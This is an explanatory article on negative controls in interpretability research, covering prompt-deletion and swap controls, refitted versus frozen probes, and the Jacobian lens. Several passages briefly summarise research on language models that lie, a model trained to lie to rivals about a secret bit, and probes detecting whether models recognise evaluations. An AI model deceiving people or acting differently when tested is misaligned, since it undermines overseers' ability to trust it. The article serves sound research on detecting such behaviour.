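# Negative controls in interpretability: testing whether a located effect depends on the evidence it is said to read

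## What a negative control tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its output, using the numbers inside the network as well as its answers. In work on language models, researchers often report that a particular layer, direction, component or position in the text carries a particular piece of information. For example, they might report that halfway through a model's layers, the internal state at the last word of a detective story already encodes the culprit's identity. Such a finding is a located effect, and the part of the prompt that should explain it, here the clue, is the key evidence.

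A negative control repeats the measurement with the key evidence missing. For example, if a model's internal state identifies the culprit in a story because the model has processed a clue, the same measurement should fail on the same story without the clue. If it still succeeds, something else produced the result. Negative controls are much older than language models, and applying them to prompts takes some care, because deleting a sentence to remove its information also shortens the prompt and often removes a mention of a name that appears in the answer.

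### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

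Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express this as a running sum. In simplified notation:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the token's initial vector and h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The terms a are the contributions of attention, whose parallel units (attention heads) bring in information from other positions. The terms m are the contributions of the multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

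An activation can depend only on tokens at its own position or earlier. Activations before the clue therefore cannot depend on it, and an apparent effect of the clue there would indicate a mistake in the experiment.

### Probes, lenses and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b) from an activation h, where training on labelled examples sets W and b, and g converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the activation contains enough information to recover the property, but not that the model uses that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and the probe may have picked up only a correlate of the property. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, describes the consensus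 that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, such as the same probe with random labels, and that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

A lens is a fixed mapping from an intermediate activation to scores over the vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies the activation h(ℓ) by the unembedding matrix U, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. Middle layers may not store information in a format that U can decode. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the activation by a matrix J(ℓ) before unembedding. J(ℓ) is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer at the same and later positions. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation inclines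 the model to produce, now or later. A lens isn't trained to find culprits, so it can't learn a shortcut from labelled stories as a probe can, but a suspect's name may still rank high for reasons unrelated to the clue.

Activation patching changes a model's computation, unlike probes and lenses, which are readouts that only describe what the activations contain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on a form in which the researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt, writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on another, and observes the output. (The technique is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", among other names.) In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the donor prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and the receiving prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". If the second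 prompt yields "Paris" after the patch, the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in that context. But the patch copies everything in the activation, so this result alone doesn't show which part of the donor prompt mattered.

### Controls in the laboratory and in epidemiology

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective structure. The negative control contains no compound and should show 0% inhibition. If biofilm fails to grow there, something other than the compounds is suppressing it. The positive control contains an antibiotic that reliably gives 100% inhibition, which shows that the experiment can detect inhibition. Interpretability experiments need both controls, because a null readout after the clue is removed is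 informative only if the readout could have detected an effect. Hunter and colleagues note that usage varies widely across fields, and some researchers call a group on standard treatment a negative control.

In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularised the term in epidemiology, where researchers must often study treatments that people chose for themselves. They took their model from the laboratory, where an experimenter can leave out the essential ingredient, inactivate it, or look for an effect that the proposed mechanism could not produce. With a prompt, a researcher can similarly delete the clue, replace it with neutral text, or apply the readout to a question unrelated to the clue.

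Research on the influenza vaccine includes a well-known test for an impossible effect. Many observational studies had found that vaccinated older people were far less likely to die during flu season than unvaccinated ones. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and made the same comparison for the months outside the season. During the season, the vaccinated had 0.56 times the risk of death of the unvaccinated. Before the season, there was little influenza for the vaccine to prevent, so the ratio should have been close to 1. Instead it was 0.39, a larger apparent benefit than during the season.

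The likely reason is that healthier people were more inclined to get the vaccine. This bias was large enough to explain the entire association during the flu season. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses made the bias worse, moving the estimates further from 1. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, found that nearly half of the studies it covered also showed significant "effectiveness" outside the flu season, even after adjustment.

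The vaccine may still prevent some deaths, but the control gave reason to doubt that the figure of 0.56 measures its effect. A later cohort study, *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, associated vaccination with 16% fewer deaths among seniors, compared with the 44% that a ratio of 0.56 implies, though that study was also observational. Similarly, when a located effect fails its control, the layer may still carry some information from the clue, but the original score cannot establish how much.

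*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues placed on a valid control. It must lack the causal link under study, and it must share the biases that could imitate that link. The months before the flu season qualify because the same healthy people are in the vaccinated group. For a detective story, the second condition means that the control has to be the same story, not an unrelated text such as a cake recipe. A readout will not find the culprit in a recipe, but a recipe also has no suspects and no question about a thief, so the failure doesn't show whether those features produced the original result.

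Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that a result near zero can come from opposing biases that cancel. For example, a readout might be biased towards whichever suspect the story names last and also towards whichever has the lower-status job, and these biases could cancel on average.

### Variants of a prompt

The table shows the main variants, applied to an invented story: "A necklace vanished from a hotel safe. Only Anna, the manager, and Boris, the porter, had keys. Police found the necklace in Boris's locker. The thief was". Each variant changes only the third sentence, the clue.

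| Variant | What stands in place of the clue | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Answer priors, sentence frame |
| Length-matched neutral replacement | "The hotel stood near the old harbour." | Length |
| Irrelevant-fact replacement | "Police found an umbrella in the lobby." | Mere presence of evidence |
| Counterfactual swap | "Police found the necklace in Anna's locker." | Any habit that yields the same name whatever the clue |

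An answer prior is a tendency to favour one answer before any evidence comes in. Models learn from a great deal of fiction, so a model may treat a porter as a more likely thief than a manager. The sentence frame is the wording around the clue. "The thief was" is naturally followed by a name, and the story contains two, so a lens will probably show a suspect whether or not there is a clue. Deleting the clue leaves both influences at full strength, so the score on the shortened prompt includes any effect they have on their own.

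Deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of every later token, which alone can change some measurements. *Rift* (2026), a study of what happens inside models when they lie, measured the rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions across which they spread. Rank depends on prompt length, and the lying prompts were longer because they contained role-play instructions. A rerun on 20 geographical facts padded the honest prompts to equal length with repeated "Note:" tokens. Padding raised the honest value from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts, which still scored higher for all 20 facts. So length explained about a quarter of the original gap. It might explain somewhat more, since repeating one token probably adds less to the rank than an equal amount of varied text would.

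A length-matched control requires choosing how to count length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies in a conversation with a short neutral text to test how much those replies influence what comes later. Because this also shortens the conversation, a second version repeats the neutral text until it matches the original reply's length. The paper counts length in chunks of text between spaces for every model, whereas *Rift* checks token counts with the model's own tokenizer. Tokens determine positions inside the model, so matching by chunks can leave a small difference in token count.

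A single replacement rarely shows which property of a passage matters. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), which studies how repeating a word changes a model's predictions, takes a block of thirty copies of a target word and either deletes it or replaces it with thirty random nouns or thirty copies of an unrelated word. If the random nouns have the same effect as the original block, its length is enough to explain the effect. If the repeated unrelated word does but the random nouns don't, the cause is repetition, whichever word is repeated. If neither does, the effect depends on which word is repeated.

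The irrelevant-fact replacement swaps the evidence for a sentence that has the form of a clue but implicates nobody, such as "Police found an umbrella in the lobby." It tests whether any report of a police discovery is enough to shift the readout towards a particular suspect.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has several hundred two-suspect stories like the one above. A readout at the final position predicts the culprit correctly in 90% of them. When the researcher deletes the clue, the readout predicts the same person in 50%, the rate expected by chance. When the researcher changes the clue to implicate the other suspect, the readout predicts that suspect in 88%.

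The comparison of 90% with 50% shows that the readout depends on the clue. Priors, sentence frame and everything else in the story together do no better than chance, and the clue adds 40 percentage points. That difference is the specificity of the effect, the part that remains after subtracting the control. (How precisely anyone can know that a score is at chance is a separate matter, and it depends on the number of stories, among other things.)

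The comparison does not show whether the readout depends on the clue's content or only on its presence. Suppose the culprit in every original story is the suspect named second, and any sentence beginning "Police found" tips the readout towards the second name. The readout could then score 90% with the clue and 50% without it, regardless of whose locker the police opened. Deleting the clue cannot separate the two kinds of dependence, because it removes the clue's presence and content together. The swap can separate them because it keeps a clue of the same form and length in the same place and changes only whom it implicates. A readout that merely favoured the second name would name the newly implicated suspect in only about 10% of the swapped stories. A result of 88% rules out that explanation and shows that the readout depends on whom the clue implicates.

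If the readout still identifies the culprit in 90% of cases with the clue, but identifies the same person in 80% of cases without it, the specificity falls to 10 points. "This position carries the information in the clue" is then no longer a good description of the 90%, because most of that score is available from the rest of the story. Perhaps the author gave each culprit a motive in the opening lines, or made the porter the culprit in most of the stories.

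The clue could still matter more than 10 points suggest, since a readout that is right 80% of the time without it has only 20 points left to gain. Suppose the readout follows the clue in a share p of the stories and otherwise behaves as it does without the clue. With a no-clue score of 50%, the equation 0.90 = p + (1 − p) × 0.50 gives p = 0.80, while a no-clue score of 80% gives p = 0.50. After the swap, the readout should then name the other suspect in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90% of stories in the first case, close to the 88% observed, and in 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 60% in the second.

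If the no-clue score is 80% and the swap still yields 88%, the simple model is wrong. The clue overrides the rest of the story when the two conflict, even though the readout seldom depends on it when they agree. A swap result of 60% or less would suggest that the clue does not override the other cues. The original score of 90% is compatible with either result.

The swap also has a weakness. In the table, the clue about Boris's locker contains the name "Boris", and the swapped clue contains "Anna", so a readout that merely reports the most recently mentioned suspect would pass the test even if it did not depend on the discovery of the necklace. The remedy is to change the meaning while keeping the same words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how a preference can pass from one model to another through scores, does this with pairs such as "You like sloths. You dislike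 lemurs." and "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." Both versions contain the same words, with the animals in the same positions. For the hotel theft, the clue could read "Police charged Boris and released Anna" in one version and "Police released Boris and charged Anna" in the other. Anna is the last suspect mentioned in both, so a readout that switches suspects between them must depend on which verb goes with which name.

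## Decoding a judgement about evidence after the evidence is removed

The hotel stories were invented, but Kong and Li (2026) ran a similar comparison on real models in *Same Evidence, Different Target*. They tried to decode a subtler judgement, namely whether a piece of evidence is relevant to the question.

### One piece of evidence, two questions

Suppose researchers want to know whether a programme raised test scores, so they compare schools that took part with schools that did not. The comparison works only if scores in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme. Researchers usually check this "parallel trends" condition by looking at scores from before the programme. In an example from Kong and Li, the two groups had followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics. This evidence supports the condition if the question concerns sixth-grade mathematics, but it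 is irrelevant if the question concerns ninth-grade mathematics.

The prompts offer four labels. "Favors" means the evidence supports the condition named in the prompt, and "Challenges" means the evidence counts against that condition. "Unresolved" means the evidence addresses the right question but is too weak or ambiguous to settle it. "Wrong Target" means the evidence concerns a different question, however good it is.

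The benchmark has 49 pairs of prompts, each pair about a different study. The two prompts in a pair contain the same evidence, word for word, but ask different causal questions. The correct label for one prompt is Favors (in 25 pairs) or Challenges (in 24), and for the other it is always Wrong Target. The swap in the hotel story instead changed the clue and kept the question. Two human reviewers labeled the prompts without seeing the intended labels, and in 45 of the 49 pairs both reviewers chose the intended label for both prompts.

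The located effect is at the last token of the prompt, after the second-to-last layer. By then the model has processed the whole prompt but has not begun to answer. Kong and Li fixed this site before they evaluated the benchmark, so they could not pick whichever layer happened to score best. Their readout is a linear classifier trained on 144 separate prompts, spread evenly over the four labels. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. With so many more numbers than training prompts, a classifier can easily fit accidents of the training set, so they penalised large weights. They also fixed the strength of this penalty in advance.

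The table gives two scores, balanced accuracy and pair recovery, for Qwen2.5, for two versions of the prompt with something missing, and for several simpler methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the three labels, where a label's recall is the share of its prompts that the readout classifies correctly. Pair recovery is the number of pairs in which the readout classifies both prompts correctly.

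| What the classifier receives | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, full prompt | 0.659 | 21 |
| Activation, evidence omitted | 0.320 | 0 |
| Activation, evidence only | 0.498 | 0 |
| The model's scores for the four answer options | 0.545 | 8 |
| Word and letter frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.368 | 4 |
| Text embedding from RoBERTa | 0.319 | 2 |
| Text embedding from GTE-large | 0.184 | 0 |

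Balanced accuracy was 0.339 higher with the full prompt than with the evidence-omitted prompt (95% confidence interval 0.238 to 0.440) and 0.161 higher than with the evidence-only prompt (0.047 to 0.275). Kong and Li computed these intervals by resampling whole pairs, since the two prompts in a pair are not independent. Two other models gave nearly the same results on full prompts: 0.658 and 21 pairs for Qwen3-8B, and 0.654 and 18 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kong and Li tried the restricted prompts only on Qwen2.5.

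A permutation test checked whether a classifier trained on meaningless labels could do as well. The 144 training prompts come from 18 underlying scenarios. For each scenario, the test shuffled the meanings of the four labels, so that in one scenario every Favors might become Unresolved. It then retrained the classifier and scored it on the unchanged benchmark. In 1,000 repetitions, no classifier trained on shuffled labels matched the real one on either score, for any of the three models. This shows that the activations contain real information about the labels. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and anything that could predict them, including crude cues such as the tone of the evidence, so the test cannot show what the real classifier relied on.

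### How far the wording of the evidence can go

A constant answer, such as Wrong Target every time, has a balanced accuracy of 1/3. A score of 0.659 is well above that, but a readout could score slightly higher without depending on the question at all.

Suppose a readout depends only on how the evidence is worded, and labels every favourable result Favors and every adverse one Challenges. It classifies all 25 Favors prompts and all 24 Challenges prompts correctly, and all 49 Wrong Target prompts incorrectly:

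(25/25 + 24/24 + 0/49) / 3 = 2/3 ≈ 0.667

No readout that depends on the evidence alone can do better. It must give both prompts in a pair the same label, so it can label a Wrong Target prompt correctly only by mislabeling that prompt's partner. Each trade raises one recall by 1/49 and lowers another by 1/25 or 1/24, a net loss.

The balanced accuracies of all three models fall just below this ceiling, so a readout that only tells good news from bad could produce them. But a readout that depends on the evidence alone recovers no pairs, and the Qwen2.5 readout recovered 21. The argument that the activations reflect the match between evidence and question depends on that count.

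The raw number of correct prompts supports the same conclusion. A readout that gives both prompts in a pair the same label gets at most 49 of the 98 right. The Qwen2.5 readout got 67 right: 17 Favors, 13 Challenges and 37 Wrong Target. Only the averaging over labels hides the difference, because it gives the 49 Favors and Challenges prompts twice the weight of the 49 Wrong Target prompts. The readout got neither prompt right in 3 pairs, only the Wrong Target prompt in 16, and only the Favors or Challenges prompt in 9. A perfect good-news-or-bad-news readout would have got only the Favors or Challenges prompt right in all 49 pairs.

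A baseline of zero is slightly too low, though, because a readout could recover some pairs by guessing. Suppose it identifies the direction of the evidence perfectly but guesses at random, prompt by prompt, whether the evidence is on target. If it guesses Wrong Target with probability q, it recovers a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, or about 12 pairs. The recovery rate for Qwen2.5 was 43%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 57%, so this kind of guessing is an unlikely explanation. The case is weaker for Llama, where the rate was 37% and the interval begins at 24.5%, just below the 25% that guessing could reach.

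The text baselines' failure to recover pairs is only weak evidence that pairs can't be recovered from surface wording, because 144 examples were apparently too few for these classifiers to learn even the difference between favourable and adverse results. All three classifiers had the complete text of the prompts, yet none reached even the 0.498 that Qwen2.5's activations gave for the evidence alone. The GTE-large classifier scored lower than always giving the same answer would, which was possible because it could predict Unresolved, which is never correct on the benchmark.

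### The two zeros

The restricted prompts both recovered no pairs, but the two zeros have very different weight.

With only the evidence left, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so the model produces the same activation for both and the readout gives both the same label. One of the labels must be wrong, which makes recovery impossible, as Kong and Li point out. The zero follows from the design and would be the same for any model. The informative number is the balanced accuracy of 0.498, which is about halfway between 0.333 for a constant answer and 0.659 for the full prompt. The wording of the evidence therefore provides roughly half of the full prompt's advantage over a constant answer.

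The evidence-omitted prompts keep the instructions, the study context and the question, and replace the evidence with a marker noting its omission. The two prompts in a pair still ask different questions, so a readout could have recovered pairs if the Wrong Target questions were recognisable by their style. In one pair, randomised reminder letters encourage households to install smart meters and also give tips for saving electricity. The evidence is that the letters cut electricity use even where no meter could be installed. One question asks about the effect of the meters. The other asks about a pathway through pressure from landlords to renovate, and its condition includes the phrase "prespecified materiality range". If similar phrasing marked Wrong Target throughout the benchmark, a readout could label all 49 of those prompts correctly without any evidence, call everything else Favors,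 and recover 25 pairs. With the evidence restored, it could combine the style of the question with the tone of the evidence and recover all 49 pairs, even if nothing in the activation reflected whether the evidence matched the question.

This control could therefore have overturned the finding, and it didn't. The readout found no usable cue in the questions.

The zero, however, is better described as a single finding than as 49 separate failures. Training on 144 prompts without evidence taught the classifier nothing that carried over to the benchmark. A balanced accuracy of 0.320 would result if the readout labeled 47 of the 49 Wrong Target prompts correctly and everything else incorrectly, and the upper end of the 95% interval (0.299 to 0.333) is the score of a constant answer. Both numbers suggest that the readout answered Wrong Target almost every time, and a constant answer can never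 recover a pair. Even 49 independent failures would leave room for a small true recovery rate.

### Earlier versions in language inference

Researchers in natural language processing developed both halves of this design years earlier. They usually worked on language inference, a task in which a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label, such as using "nobody" or "never" in contradictions.

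The evidence-omitted prompt is such a test, which is called a partial-input baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran one on ten datasets. On six, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, it gave that label every time, much as the Qwen2.5 readout seems to have settled on Wrong Target.

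When a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still contain shortcuts that combine both inputs. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the two together revealed the label. A baseline given one half would fail, but a system given both could score perfectly without understanding either sentence. They found a milder case in SNLI, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis let a classifier solve 15% of the examples it could not solve from the hypothesis alone.

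In Kong and Li's experiment, the obvious shortcut of this kind is word overlap. The evidence about reminder letters mentions conservation tips, as does the condition it addresses, while the condition in the other prompt mentions landlords. The restricted prompts cannot reveal a readout that relies on this overlap, because each contains only one side of the match. The TF-IDF classifier cannot reveal it either, because it adds up a weight for each word or fragment and cannot represent that a word occurs in two places. Kong and Li also retrained the readout nine times, each time leaving out one family of diagnostics and testing on that family, and again recovered 21 pairs. This rules out memorised patterns specific to a family, but not word overlap, which would carry over from one family to the next.

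How much this matters depends on what one hopes to find. Noticing that "sixth-grade" appears in both the evidence and the question is a legitimate part of judging relevance, but it is a much simpler ability than telling a direct effect from a total effect, which some of the other pairs require. To help separate the two abilities, one could use pairs in which the Wrong Target question shares more words with the evidence than the right question does.

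Pair recovery also has a precedent. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test examples from ten existing datasets, usually changing the correct answer. Their measure, contrast consistency, gave credit only when a model was right on every version. They noted that a failure shows the model's decision boundary is wrong, but a success cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write out every nearby example.

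### Refitted and frozen readouts

As in a partial-input baseline, Kong and Li trained a new readout on the reduced input. For each restricted prompt, they removed the same material from the 144 training prompts before fitting the readout. They could instead have frozen the readout trained on the full prompts and applied it to benchmark prompts without evidence, which is also a negative control but tests something different.

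| | Refitted without the evidence | Trained on full prompts, then frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a readout learn the label from what remains? | Does the original readout still give the label? |
| If it succeeds | What remains contains a cue, which the original readout may or may not have relied on | The original readout relied at least partly on something other than the evidence |
| If it fails | The classifier found no cue it could learn from these training prompts | The original readout needed the evidence, or the edit disturbed the activations in some other way |

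When a judgement can still be decoded after the evidence is removed, the result is easy to over-interpret. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes finding that a dataset contains a cue from finding that a model trained on full inputs relies on it, and tests for reliance with counterfactual inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction.

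Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows both designs at work on one problem. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and had taken their accuracy as a sign that models recognise when someone is testing them. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, froze it and applied it to user requests rewritten in the format of a benchmark. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, so it had relied on format. A new probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, made that error on only 7.2%. The activations therefore did contain something that separated the two groups apart from format, although the first probe had not used it. (That something may not be purpose either, since the test questions and user requests came from different datasets.)

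A frozen readout can also fail while the information is still there. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation holds the same value y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one recovers y perfectly from the second coordinate. Jiang also deleted the direction a probe had found in a small model trained to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A refitted probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion.

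Refitting can also mislead in the other direction, by making a stable representation look unstable. In the game used in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model learns a secret bit and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the bit from conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 versions of the instructions. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Probes refitted for each version scored from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had inverted the representation, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 throughout. The refitted probes varied because the bit and the required answer are identical in every conversation with an ally, so the training data cannot determine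 which of the two a probe learns to read.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer than refitting it. In another comparison, Jayabahu tested a frozen probe on a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

For Kong and Li's question, refitting was the more demanding choice. A frozen readout would probably have failed on the evidence-omitted prompts even if it had never relied on the evidence. The prompt defines Unresolved partly as a case where decisive information is unavailable, and a marker saying that the evidence was omitted fits that definition well. If the marker pushed every prompt towards Unresolved, the frozen readout would score zero. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in an unchanged classifier. When neutral boilerplate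 replaced the evidence, the classifier gave the same answer to 90.7% of documents on a three-way sentiment question, so its accuracy was just the share of documents for which that answer was correct.

Refitting lets the classifier adjust to the marker and use any other cue that predicts the label. Because the refitted classifier failed, it is unlikely that the original 21 pairs came from the questions alone. It is still possible, because a classifier with 144 examples and 3,584 numbers per example can miss a cue. Running the frozen readout as well would have taken almost no extra work, and any pairs it recovered without the evidence would have counted directly against the finding.

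### Decodable and used

Kong and Li limit their conclusion to what a linear readout can recover at one site. They do not claim that the model uses this information when it answers, and their results give some reason for doubt. The model recovered only 4 pairs when they took its highest-scored option of the four as its answer. A classifier trained on those four scores, with the same 144 examples as the main readout, recovered 8. Much of what the readout found in the activation therefore did not appear in the answer scores one layer later.

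In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a wider gap on yes-or-no causal questions. They trained a readout only on questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions where the evidence contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, the readout recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Changing the activation along the direction they had identified changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, so the layer can influence the answer, but changing the readable direction alone was not enough to correct them.

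Jayabahu's game is the clearest case. In a model trained to lie to rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the secret bit perfectly, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

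## Reading words from intermediate layers with and without the evidence

Kong and Li had to train their readout on labelled prompts. A researcher using a lens can check where a word such as "false" or "Barcelona" ranks without fitting anything to the question under study.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, the lens uses one matrix:

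J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation after layer ℓ at position t, and L is the last layer. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a grid of numbers for how strongly each entry of the final activation responds to a small change in each entry of the earlier one. E is the average over positions and text sequences. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the word's particular role in that prompt.

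To read an activation h, the researcher computes:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here, norm is the rescaling the model applies before unembedding, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens. This lens works fairly well near the output and less well in earlier layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompts that require an intermediate step, such as working out "Mars" before answering "red". They knew the intermediate word in advance, and it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked this word higher than the logit lens did on all six kinds, narrowly on two and by a wide margin on four. It was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, which makes sense because it also averages over later positions.

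*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the Jacobian lens, sorts the lens's output into predictions of the next few tokens and words for important concepts. The lens doesn't show which kind a word is. If "false" ranks high at the end of "the claim is", it may reflect a judgement about the claim, or only that "false" is a natural next word.

### How a list of plausible words misleads

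Suppose a researcher applies a lens to a 40-token detective story at 20 layers and prints the ten highest-ranked words for each activation, 8,000 words in all. If they decide what to look for after seeing the printout, they can find support for almost any account of the model's reasoning.

Lens scores also favor common words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, examined a constant that both lenses add to each token's score in GPT-2, a small, old model. The constant correlated with how common the token is (0.656). At the earliest layer, subtracting it moved the median rank of the model's own next token under the logit lens from 43 to 910.

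Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and "orange" appeared at the top of the lens output. In the negative control, which omitted the instruction, the target words almost never appeared. The effect therefore depended on the instruction, but not necessarily on the request to focus, because merely mentioning a concept could raise it in the lens output almost as much as asking Claude to focus on it.

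*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, rates the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and its author expects false positives. A commenter on the review tested this by using the lens to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659) on matched prompts without hints. If these are AUROC values, the whole interval for the second score lies above 0.5, although the commenter called that score chance. In that case, part of the 0.746 may have nothing to do with the hint.

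### Refutation words and the sentence frame

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, used fixed word lists instead of scanning the top of the ranking. The lists covered support ("true", "correct", "confirmed" and others), refutation ("false", "wrong", "myth") and hedging ("depends", "maybe", "unclear"), and included Chinese equivalents. They applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-4B at the second-to-last token of each prompt, added up the probabilities of the words in each list, and took the base-10 logarithm of the sum, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten.

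Their first experiment had three conditions with 20 prompts each:

- **Conflicting evidence:** an authoritative source asserts a true fact and a weaker source denies it. The prompt ends "Therefore, the claim that … is".
- **False belief:** the user states a common myth as a belief. The prompt ends "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is".
- **Factual control:** for example, "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is".

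Three findings seemed striking. With conflicting evidence, refutation words were more probable than in the factual control, by 4.1 orders of magnitude at layer 24 and 4.7 at layer 26. Their probability then fell by a median of 2.4 orders of magnitude towards the output, as if the model had reached a verdict and suppressed it. In all 20 false-belief prompts, hedging words were more probable than refutation words, which suggested sustained uncertainty.

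But the conditions also differed in grammar. "The claim that … is" calls for a word like "true" or "false", "the answer to whether … is" calls for something like "depends", and the factual prompt calls for the name of a currency. The factual control therefore lacked the conflict but didn't share the sentence frame, so it failed the second of the two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues placed on a negative control. A second experiment kept the frames fixed:

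| First interpretation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict causes a surge of refutation words | Same frame, but the weaker source agrees | Refutation words still 2.4 to 3.5 orders above the factual control |
| A false belief causes hedging | Same frame, but the belief is true | No significant difference in hedging at any layer |
| The model suppresses its verdict | Let the model write 12 more tokens | The model stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

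The frame alone multiplied the probability of refutation words by roughly 250 to 3,000. The disagreement between the sources multiplied it by a further factor of only about ten, and this extra effect was marginally statistically significant. The hedging result is less conclusive than the table may suggest, because 20 prompts per group can reveal only a fairly large difference. Still, most of the hedging clearly doesn't require a false belief.

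The last check compares the lens output with the model's behaviour instead of removing evidence. If the model writes "false" immediately after the prompt, then the "false" that the lens showed in the middle layers was the word the model was about to write, not a hidden verdict.

### Why the ratio survived

What survived the controls was the balance between the two kinds of judgement words:

B = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T

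F is the total probability of the refutation words and T that of the support words. If a sentence frame multiplies both by the same factor g, the factor drops out:

log₁₀(gF) − log₁₀(gT) = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T

"The claim that … is" makes both "true" and "false" more likely, so it should affect B much less than it affects F.

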